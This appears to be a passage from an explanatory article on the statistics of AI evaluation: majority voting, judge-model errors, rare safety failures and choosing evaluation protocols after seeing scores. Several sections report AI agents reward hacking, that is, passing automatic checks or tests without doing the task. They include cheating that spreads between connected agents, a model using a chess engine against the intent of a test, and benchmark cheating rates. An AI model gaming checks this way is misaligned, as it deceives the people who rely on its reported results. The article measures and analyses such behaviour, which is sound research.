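*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) extends the analysis to any mixture of success rates on yes-or-no items. Success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 are equally far from a half, so voting raises accuracy on one item by exactly as much as it lowers it on the other. If equal numbers of items have these two rates, their average accuracy is 50% for any number of votes. The curve is therefore affected only by the surplus of items on one side of a half at each distance from it. If the surplus is on the upper side at every distance, more votes never lower accuracy. If it is on the upper side far from a half and on the lower side close to it, accuracy eventually falls. Liu also constructs a population of items whose curve changes direction infinitely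 often, although all the rises and falls together can't exceed 50 percentage points.

The same analysis shows that the number of draws per item limits what an evaluator can learn. Five draws per item are enough to determine the accuracy of votes over one, three and five draws. They aren't enough, in general, to determine the accuracy of votes over more draws, because two populations can produce identical five-draw results and still differ in accuracy on larger votes. Adding items makes the estimates for up to five draws more precise but doesn't determine the accuracy of larger votes.

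Within that range, the evaluator doesn't need any new calls. If S of an item's R recorded draws are right, its three-vote accuracy is the share of possible sets of three draws that contain at least two right ones. With three right draws out of five, that is 7 sets out of 10. Averaging this over items gives the benchmark's three-vote accuracy. The same draws also give the marginal score, so there is no reason to report only the vote.

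### What two draws per item can tell

Even two draws per item are informative. Liu's *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) proves limits on the accuracy of a vote from just two numbers: μ, the single-draw accuracy, and ν, the share of items on which both draws are right. Three-vote accuracy must lie between

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

Model A has a μ of 0.60 and a ν of 0.42, so its three-vote accuracy is between 58.2% and 67.2%. Model B has the same μ but a ν of 0.36, which is only possible if its success rate is the same on every item, so its three-vote accuracy is exactly 64.8%. A second draw is therefore enough to distinguish models that look identical on one draw. In practice, μ and ν are estimates, which widens the range.

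A simpler rule follows from the lower limit. If exactly one of the two draws is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, a majority vote over three answers must be more accurate than a single answer. For model B, exactly one draw is right 48% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so voting is sure to help. For model A, the figures are 36% and 22%, so the rule doesn't determine whether voting helps.

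Liu tested three small open models on two yes-or-no tasks: QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. At temperature 0.2, two answers from Qwen2.5-7B to the same QNLI item differed in correctness only about 0.6% of the time. Voting over three or five answers could therefore raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

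A system can gain a lot from voting and still perform poorly. For Llama 3.1-8B on QQP, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased the five-vote gain from −0.06 to 2.57 points but lowered single-draw accuracy from 65.3% to 60.2%. Even after voting, accuracy was about 2.6 points lower at the higher temperature.

Voting can also reverse a ranking. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 scored 0.86 points below Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 0.2 with a single sampled answer, but 1.04 points above it with a majority vote over five.

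### Votes that entrench a judge's mistakes

Judge models also make systematic errors, and repeating the same judgement entrenches them. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had judge models check whether research reports and records of coding agents' work met specific requirements, called rubrics. People had already labelled the correct verdicts. Six judges gave nine verdicts on each rubric in a sample of the benchmark.

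Voting improved most of the judges' scores on the coding rubrics, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 3.3 points with three votes and 4.0 with nine, but GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 with three votes and lost 3.6 with nine. To see why, Peng and colleagues split the rubrics by whether GPT-OSS-120B was right in more or fewer than half of its nine verdicts. It was right in fewer than half on 19.8% of the rubrics, and voting made its results on those rubrics steadily worse.

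| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts in the second group | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The last figure has to be zero, because the same nine verdicts define the group. Sorting rubrics this way would produce a decline even if the verdicts were random coin tosses, but the one-vote figure in this group would then be about 36%. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the judge was usually wrong on these rubrics for some stable reason, which more votes couldn't fix.

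The 3.6-point loss is less certain. The sample had only around 170 coding rubrics, and the score gives the group of rubrics that the agent met the same weight as the group that it failed. If the sample resembled the full benchmark, the agent failed only about 30 rubrics, so a few changed verdicts could move the score by several points. Voting on safety verdicts has another problem, because the minority verdict may be the important one.

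### Ties, unreadable answers and different spellings

An even number of votes can end in a tie. Breaking ties at random is fair, but on yes-or-no items the last vote then adds no accuracy. If p is 0.8, three votes and four votes both give 89.6%. Counting ties as wrong would lower the four-vote figure to 81.9%, so a report should state how it handles ties. Breaking ties alphabetically is a bad idea for multiple-choice questions because it favours option (A).

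With exactly two votes, random tie-breaking gains nothing however many possible answers there are. If the two draws have success rates p and q, the vote is right with probability

pq + ½[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] = (p + q)/2,

which is just the average accuracy of the two draws.

Choosing the most frequent answer also differs from requiring more than half of the draws to be right. Liu drew nine answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 496 GSM8K problems. The right answer was the most frequent on 93.3% of problems but made up more than half of the draws on 92.7%, because the wrong answers sometimes differed from each other. Single-draw accuracy was 91.9%.

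The evaluator also needs a rule for answers that the software can't read. Peng and colleagues replaced an unreadable verdict with a random one, and Liu counted it as "No". Suppose a judge is right in 90% of its readable replies, but 20% of its replies are unreadable. Random replacement lowers its success rate to 82% on every item. Counting unreadable replies as "No" gives a success rate of 92% where the right verdict is "No" and 72% where it is "Yes". Voting will strengthen this bias if the success rate on some items falls below half.

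Leaving unreadable answers out of the vote avoids both problems, but missing answers can inflate a vote's score just as they can inflate an average. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how many readable answers a vote needs.

Different spellings of one answer cause a similar problem. If a model answers "1/2" twice, "0.5" twice and "2" three times, the wrong answer wins unless the software treats the first two as equal. The software must therefore convert answers to a standard form before counting them, which is a stricter requirement than grading each one correctly against a key.

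### Paraphrases, typos or plain repetition

The answers in a vote can come from one prompt or from several versions of it. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, compared the options on six benchmarks, with 400 questions from each: MMLU, its translation into 14 languages (MMMLU), MMMU (questions with images), Humanity's Last Exam, MATH500 and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Their main model was Claude 4.5 Haiku at temperature 0.75, and all prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The three main methods were:

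- **Resampling:** the same question every time, which is self-consistency.
- **Paraphrases:** Haiku itself wrote all the rewordings in one extra call, with instructions to keep the meaning and the answer options.
- **Typos:** each word had a 5% chance of a swapped, missing or extra letter or a similar error, up to ten per question.

For each method and benchmark, they chose K from 2, 4 and 6 using questions held out from the final test. They broke ties at random. The next table gives the average gain over a single call. Its last column gives the share of questions on which the answers differed, for K = 4 and excluding the film reviews.

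| Method | Gain (points) | 95% interval | Not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 27.4% |
| Typos | 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.2 | 37.8% |
| Resampling | 0.9 | 0.0 to 1.8 | 22.8% |

Typos caused the most disagreement, but voting over them improved accuracy less than voting over paraphrases. On MATH500, typos left 38.0% of questions without a unanimous answer, compared with 8.3% for paraphrases, possibly in part because they damaged numbers or formulas. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that a paraphrase can lead the model to a better reading of the question, while a typo often just produces a wrong answer. This fits the binomial formula. A change to the input makes the vote more accurate if it raises an item's chance of a correct answer from below a half to above it, but disagreement also rises when that chance falls from 0.95 to 0.7.

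The advantage of paraphrases over resampling was statistically significant, but it amounted to only about 21 of 2,400 questions. The difference between typos and resampling was not significant. Because K was chosen separately on held-out data, the methods didn't always use the same number of votes in the main comparison. K was 2 for resampling on two of the six benchmarks and for paraphrases on MMMU.

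With two votes and random tie-breaking, resampling has an expected gain of zero. Yet it gained 1.25 points on MMMLU with K = 2, and two paraphrases gained 2 points on MMMU. Both gains could be luck, since they amount to five and eight questions out of 400. The paraphrases may also have been easier to answer than the originals. Or there may have been three votes, because the paper's formula uses K answers but its analysis of disagreement uses K + 1, apparently including one to the original question.

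In a test of up to ten votes on MATH500, accuracy with paraphrases peaked at five votes, while resampling kept improving and had nearly caught up by ten. On that benchmark, at least, the main benefit of paraphrases was reaching the same accuracy with fewer calls.

On MMMU, slightly rotating the images and changing their brightness and contrast raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but rewording the question as well lowered accuracy to 65.1%, a point below a single call.

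The gains were also smaller for stronger models. On MMMLU, a vote over paraphrases added 2.75 points for Haiku, 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.25, or one question, for Claude 4.5 Opus. A vote over prompts with typos lowered Opus from 88.25% to 87.0%. All three models are from one family and newer models are stronger, so the results are weak evidence about what voting would add for current frontier models.

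An earlier experiment shows how much the results depend on the quality of the rewording. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) asked seven older models about 12,500 facts, with 30 versions of each question. They added up the probabilities each model gave to identical answers and chose the answer with the highest total. This improved accuracy for three models and lowered it for the other four.

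Many of the versions were poor. They were made by replacing words with synonyms, dropping common words, or translating the question into another language and back. One question asked where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried, and a version translated through Japanese began "Where are the goodly places?" Four of the 30 versions produced the right answer, Heidelberg, but seven produced "Erlangen, Germany", which won the vote. Others produced just "Erlangen", which the method counted as a different answer. When Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the paraphrases and left out one kind of fact that was hard to reword, a fourth model improved.

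Voting over varied wordings can raise accuracy substantially and still do worse than a single good prompt. In one of Liu's QNLI tests, Phi-4-mini received one of eight wordings at random on each call. Taking the majority answer from three calls raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%, but a single call with the direct question, one of the eight wordings, scored 84.3% on the same items. An evaluator who wants to show that varied wording helps should therefore compare the vote with both the average single prompt and the best one.

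### Correlated errors and weighted votes

The binomial formula assumes that draws on a given item are independent. A vote across several templates doesn't quite fit this, because each template has its own success rate on the item and some templates tend to fail together. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan et al., 2022) measured how much the errors of two prompts overlap, using GPT-J-6B, an early open model, on three language tasks. The overlap is the number of items both prompts got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. It averaged about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for two prompts with 60% accuracy and independent errors.

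Some of that overlap comes from hard items. Two independent draws from model A are both wrong on 22% of items and at least one is wrong on 58%, a ratio of 0.38. So the comparison shows that errors cluster on the same items, but not whether the prompts share errors beyond that.

An ordinary majority vote can do worse than the average prompt. Using five prompts per task, Arora and colleagues found that it gained 2.2 points on one task but lost 2 points on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. They proposed a weighted vote instead, using weak supervision to estimate each prompt's accuracy without knowing the right answers.

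A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose three prompts answer yes-or-no items, their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate on both kinds of item. Let cᵢ be twice prompt i's accuracy minus 1. For any two prompts, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals cᵢ × cⱼ. If prompt 1 agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and prompts 2 and 3 agree with each other 58% of the time, the three products are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Then

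c₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64,

so c₁ is 0.8 and prompt 1's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 70% for the other two. (The equations would also fit if every prompt were usually wrong, so the method has to assume that most are better than chance.)

The best weight for an independent vote is log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)), which is 2.20 for prompt 1 and 0.85 for each of the others. Prompt 1 therefore outweighs the other two together, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a plain majority.

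Dependence between prompts can make this calculation wrong. If prompts 2 and 3 always gave the same answer, they would decide every plain vote, and accuracy would be 70%. Because they always agreed, the equations would also give them an accuracy of 100% and prompt 1 only 66%. Arora and colleagues therefore estimate which prompts depend on each other before estimating accuracies.

Across 20 tasks, the weighted vote beat a plain majority by up to 8.7 points, and did worse on four, by at most 1 point. Estimating the dependencies affected nine tasks, adding 2.2 points on average. In a separate test on RTE with ten public prompts and the model T0, the average prompt scored 64.6%, a plain majority 60.6% and the weighted vote 69.7%.

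These models are now very old. The vote weights also complicate evaluation because they depend on the answers to all the items, so adding or removing some items can change the winning answer on another. An evaluator who uses a weighted vote should set the weights on separate items, keep them fixed, and publish them.

No weighting can remove an error that most of the voters share. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the limit for a vote across different models. They assume that every model has the same accuracy α, above a half, and that each model's chance of error depends on a normally distributed variable, with a correlation ρ between any two models' variables. With an unlimited number of models, the error rate falls only to

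Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If each model is 80% accurate and ρ is 0.5, the limit is 11.7%. If ρ is 0.25, it is 4.6%. This is the share of questions on which a typical model from the population is more likely to be wrong than right, just as model A's limit of 60% was the share of its items above a half. Adding a less accurate model with different weaknesses can therefore help more than adding another strong model that fails on the same questions.

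## Rare failures that an aggregate hides

A majority vote shows what a model usually does on an item, and so does the median of right-or-wrong marks. Neither is a good way to look for hazards, because one harmful answer can do damage however many harmless ones the model also gives.

### The arithmetic of a 2% failure

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt in 2% of draws, independently each time. With p = 0.02,

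P(most of five draws are harmful) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.008%,

P(at least one of five draws is harmful) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 9.6%,

P(at least one of 100 uses is harmful) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

An evaluator who takes the majority vote of five sampled answers would record the prompt as harmful about once in 13,000 evaluations. If users send the prompt 100 times, at least one answer will probably be harmful.

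Voting hides only some kinds of failure. Suppose models E and F both fail in 2% of draws on average. E fails in 2% of draws on every prompt, while F always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. The table gives the chance of seeing a failure.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| One draw on a random prompt | 2% | 2% |
| Majority of five draws on a random prompt | 0.008% | 2% |
| Any of 100 draws on one random prompt | 87% | 2% |
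| Any of 100 draws, each on a new random prompt | 87% | 87% |

A vote hides only model E's failures. If 100 users each ask something different, the two models are equally likely to harm someone.

The 87% figures depend on the draws being independent. The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate, so it is two per 100 uses even if the failures come in clusters.

Failures are likely to cluster when AI agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could cheat by passing an automatic check without properly doing the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A failure rate measured on isolated agents can therefore be far too low for connected ones, because exposure to a failure raises the rate.

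### What zero failures show

If an evaluator sees no failures in n independent draws, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Draws without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
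|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The shortcut is poor for very small samples but accurate from about 20 draws upward. An evaluator needs 149 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs 2% of the time.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) includes a small sample with no failures. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would test "your ability" and left a chess engine within its reach. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. The definition clearly made a difference, since without one a split this extreme would happen by chance about once in 53,000 times. But with only five attempts, the true rate of engine use under the definition could still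 be as high as 45%.

The value of n also depends on the claim. Suppose a model has no failures in 100 draws on each of 90 prompts. Its average failure rate on those 90 prompts is then below about 3/9,000, or 0.03%. For a claim about other prompts of the same kind, n is only 90, so the model could regularly fail on up to about 3% of them.

### Stability is not the same as safety

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

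For Llama 3.1 8B, a single draw agreed with the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. A majority of three draws agreed 95.1% of the time, and a majority of ten 97.8%. With the temperature fixed, single-draw agreement ranged from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. That comparison used the majority label of only five answers, including the draw itself.

Larsen calls the majority label the "ground truth" and counts any disagreement with it as a misclassification. But the label only records the model's most common behaviour, so the 92.5% measures stability, not risk. One request in the study got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full compliances. Its reference label is "refuse", so a draw that returns a full compliance counts as an error. Taking more draws and voting makes the evaluator more likely to record a refusal. An evaluator who picked five of the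 20 answers at random and looked for any full compliance would find one 60% of the time.

Larsen also found that for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), at least one of the 20 answers complied in full. Among these combinations, the median expected number of attempts to get a compliant answer was two, so many of the failures were not rare. Twenty answers are also too few to catch most of the rare failures, since a failure with a 2% chance per answer appears in only about a third of sets of 20.

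Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt and voting for high-stakes decisions. Voting suits a product that also takes the majority of several drafts, but if the product returns a single answer, voting only hides the risk that the answer is a rare failure.

### Three draws or a hundred

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tests four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Each model answered every prompt three times and then, in a separate phase, 100 times, both at temperature 0. For every model, the share of prompts with no failure was lower with 100 answers than with three.

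The share was almost bound to fall, because a prompt with a 2% failure rate gets through three draws without a failure 94% of the time, but through 100 draws only 13% of the time. The result confirms that some failures are intermittent, but the size of the fall depends on the number of draws as well as on the model.

In Broadwater's main example, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal safety scores with three draws per prompt, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 draws per prompt, 19.5% of Gemma's answers failed, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. Broadwater concludes that the three-draw evaluation hid a large difference in risk.

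The number of draws can't explain this, because it doesn't change the expected average. The safety score gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for one that doesn't clearly refuse a harmful request, and 0 for anything worse. Applying the same rule to the labels from the 100-draw phase gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the average over 270 answers (three for each of 90 prompts) has a standard error of less than 2 points. Something else must have differed between the phases, perhaps the way the answers were graded or combined.

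The definition of failure also has a large effect. The next table gives failure rates over 100 draws per prompt under three definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, and most of Gemma's were answers without an explicit refusal. Under the judge's instructions, an answer failed if it suggested an alternative to a harmful request without clearly refusing, so some of Gemma's failures may have been harmless. An evaluator should report each kind of failure separately, because a garbled answer and a dangerous one have different consequences.

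Broadwater finds that estimated failure rates stabilize after about 20 to 50 draws per prompt. That is a reasonable number for estimating an average, but if a particular prompt fails 2% of the time, 50 draws still have a 36% chance of missing the failure. More draws are often affordable when the answers are short. Broadwater estimates that going from three draws to 50 on 225 prompts raises the cost per model from $0.06 to $0.95, including the judge.

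### Failure rates, any failure and the worst template

The simplest alternative to a vote is the failure rate per draw, which is the marginal score except that it counts failures instead of right answers. It doesn't depend on the number of draws, and multiplying it by the expected number of uses gives the expected number of failures.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

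*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. The article describes the 0.8% as a share of scenarios, which can't be right, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario. The mistake matters because the share of scenarios with any cheating would usually be higher than the share of runs with cheating.

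A rate per draw is an average, so it doesn't show where the failures are. A mean of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats in 20% of runs in a single scenario and never in the others. Publishing the rate for each scenario would distinguish the two, although five runs give only a rough estimate of each rate. Even the overall averages are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%.

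The share of items with any failure shows how widely failures are spread. But it rises with the number of draws, so it is comparable between models only at the same number. If an item has S failures in R recorded draws, the chance that a random set of k of those draws includes a failure is

1 − C(R − S, k)/C(R, k),

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging this over the items puts a model with 100 draws per item and one with 20 on the same footing, for any k up to 20.

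Any-failure figures can also differ greatly from per-attempt rates when people do the testing. On one Gray Swan panel about attempts to make models misbehave, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded, while 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent only 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Success was therefore very uneven across participants, probably because some were much more skilled than others and many sent few messages. Neither figure alone is enough to predict what a determined expert could do.

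Evaluators can also report the failure rate under the worst template or variant. This suits a developer who can't control how people phrase their requests, because an average over many harmless templates can hide a serious failure under one. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that offered opportunities to cheat. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. Harder variants change the task itself, not just its wording, so evaluators should report a separate rate for each level of difficulty.

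The worst measured failure rate in a set tends to be an overestimate, because it is partly bad luck. Suppose ten templates all have a true failure rate of 2% and the evaluator takes 100 draws from each. The highest of the ten measured rates will average about 4.4%. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can use half of the draws to find the worst template and the other half to measure its rate.

### Combining verdicts on one answer

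Voting is much easier to justify when the answer being judged is fixed and only the verdict on it varies. In clear cases, an answer either breaks a safety rule or doesn't. If a judge model gives different verdicts on the same answer, the difference is measurement noise, and taking the majority verdict can remove some of it.

In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text under all five seeds at temperature 0 for 154 requests. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels on nine of them, so those apparent changes in behaviour came from the judge. The same happened with Llama 3.1 8B on only one of 643 requests.

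This noise especially distorts any-failure metrics, because a single false alarm makes an item count as failed. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers at random, an item with 100 safe answers has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each answer reduces that chance to 3%.

The evaluator has to combine the verdicts within each answer before looking across answers. Suppose a judge gives three verdicts on each of five answers to one prompt:

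| Answer | Verdicts | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe, safe, safe | safe |
| 2 | safe, harmful, safe | safe |
| 3 | harmful, harmful, harmful | harmful |
| 4 | safe, safe, safe | safe |
| 5 | safe, safe, safe | safe |

The failure rate is one in five. A single vote across all 15 verdicts gives "safe" by 11 to 4, which hides the harmful answer. Counting every answer with at least one "harmful" verdict as a failure gives a rate of two in five, but one of those two answers is probably a false alarm.

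Rejudging only the flagged answers takes less work, but it finds only false alarms, not missed failures, so the evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. Repeated judging won't correct an error that the judge makes consistently, as Peng and colleagues found with GPT-OSS-120B. If the verdicts come from different judges, a single "harmful" verdict may come from the only judge that detected the problem. Sending such answers to a person is safer than accepting the majority verdict.

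Different kinds of evidence can help more than repeated opinions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used a judge model, hidden tests and a check for edits to the test files to detect cheating on programming tasks. They compared these methods with each other and with human review. The judge was very effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

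Some evaluations can avoid a vote by making failures easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computer tasks so that software can recognise when an agent takes one. This removes the judge's noise for the planted shortcuts, though an agent could still find one that nobody planted.

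## Choosing the protocol after seeing the scores

If evaluators don't decide in advance on the templates, temperature, number of draws and method of combining results, they can try several versions and report the one with the best score. They can also select a result unintentionally, by trying a new template when the score looks too low and stopping once it looks right.

### How much the best of several templates gains

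Suppose ten templates are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation σ of 3 points. In the earlier worked example, draw noise and the interaction between templates and items would cause this much variation on a benchmark of 100 items. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of K templates exceeds the average by an expected

σ × E[max(Z₁, ..., Z_K)],

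where each Z is a standard normal variable.

| Templates tried | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.51 |
| Expected gain (points) | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

If a developer tries ten templates and reports the best score, their model will therefore appear 4.6 points better than an equally good model tested with one template.

The evaluator can also use the other choices to select a higher score. On the same 100 items, reporting the best of three identical runs adds about 2 points. If 5% of answers are unreadable and 80% of the rest are right, the score is 80% when the evaluator excludes the unreadable answers and 76% when they count as wrong. For the earlier model that failed on one of its five templates, the evaluator could report the mean of 68, the median of 80 or the maximum of 82. The evaluator can also choose the number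 of votes, since voted scores differ from single-draw scores.

Some changes made after seeing results are justified, such as fixing a scorer that can't parse the answers. The evaluator should then regrade every model with the fixed scorer and report both the old and new scores.

### Telling luck from a better template

One template may really be better than the others. The next table compares the ten equally good templates with ten whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points.

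| | Equally good | Really different |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of measured scores | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Best template's lead on the items used to choose it | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Its expected lead on new items | 0 | 3.3 |

When scores are normally distributed, the expected real lead is the measured lead times the share of the variance that comes from real differences. The last row follows from this rule, with a share of one half in the right-hand column.

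To separate the two cases, the evaluator chooses the template on one set of items and measures it on another. The score on the held-out items is an unbiased estimate for that template, as long as the evaluator doesn't choose again after seeing it. The held-out set also has to be large enough to distinguish a lead of 3.3 points from 0 reliably. With 100 new items, the winner's measured lead over the average of the ten templates has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too large. With 400 items, the standard error is 1.4 points.

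Rerunning the winning template on the original items reduces only the effect of chance differences between sampled responses, so it is not an adequate substitute. Part of the lead comes from the template happening to suit those questions. In the example, this accounts for a third of the chance variation, so a winning template with no general advantage would still lead by about 1.5 points however often the evaluator reran it.

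### Many entries on one leaderboard

Developers can select among models as well as templates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million comparisons that users made between model answers on Chatbot Arena. They found that the site let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private models in one month before it launched Llama 4.

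Choosing the best of 27 models is partly ordinary product development, since some of them may really be better. But when Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, so some of the differences between entries are due to luck. The published score is too high because the same votes are used to choose the winner and to score it. Collecting new votes after the choice would remove this bias.

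"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private models at a time. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Singh and colleagues also point out that companies with many entries collect more of the site's data, which they can train on. New votes wouldn't solve this problem. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That gain would persist on new Arena questions, but it may not carry over to other uses.

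Messing uses the formula above to estimate how much a developer could gain by submitting 27 equally good variants and publishing the best. The estimates, in rating points, compare the human-vote leaderboard with two hypothetical versions that use judge models. A lead of 56 points corresponds to winning about 58% of votes.

| Who compares the answers | About 163 comparisons per model | 3,464 comparisons per model (projected) |
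|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one template | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models, five templates | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over judges and templates cuts the possible gain by 43%, from 56 points to 32. With more comparisons, it cuts the gain by over 80%, because most of the remaining luck then comes from the choice of judge and template.

The real leaderboard uses human votes, so the 56 points don't describe it. For Meta's 27 models, the expected gain from luck would be closer to 10 points if each had received 3,464 votes, and more if they had received fewer. The estimate for one judge also applies better to a developer who can choose the judge and template than to one who enters a leaderboard with a fixed judge, because a fixed judge's strictness affects every entry equally.

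### Research findings that depend on the prompt

Social scientists use language models to label large collections of text, such as by marking which sentences in party manifestos take a right-wing position on the economy. They then use the labels to test hypotheses, and may be tempted to choose a protocol because it gives a statistically significant effect.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models and several prompts to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one from the original human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

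Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. Among hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one for 94.4%. Among those where the human labels did show a significant effect, at least one combination failed to show it for 98.1%, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%.

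These percentages depend on how many combinations are available to search. Baumann and colleagues ran 1.4 million regressions, almost 600 per hypothesis on average. Even with perfectly unbiased labels, 60 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 95% of the time. The number of tests is a weaker explanation for the reversals, because chance rarely produces a significant effect in the wrong direction when the true effect is significant. The reversals suggest that some models mislabel one group of texts more than another.

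The 31% also needs qualifying, because a hypothesis counts as wrong whenever its p-value falls on the other side of 0.05 from the human one. When the human p-value is close to 0.05, a tiny change in the labels can be enough to cause this, and error rates for these hypotheses approached 70%.

The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in how often conclusions were wrong, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by finding a better style of prompt. Prompts can still change individual conclusions, because two prompts with the same error rate can fail on different hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

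### The Grok 3 scores

In February 2025, a dispute arose over a chart that combined voted and single-answer scores. On 19 February, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that Grok 3 (Think) had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The label "cons@64" means a majority vote over 64 answers, although the announcement doesn't explain it. The next sentence gives scores on two other benchmarks without specifying whether they also come from a vote.

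Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the single-answer scores from xAI's chart and the score of the OpenAI model beside them:

| Model | One answer | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | – |

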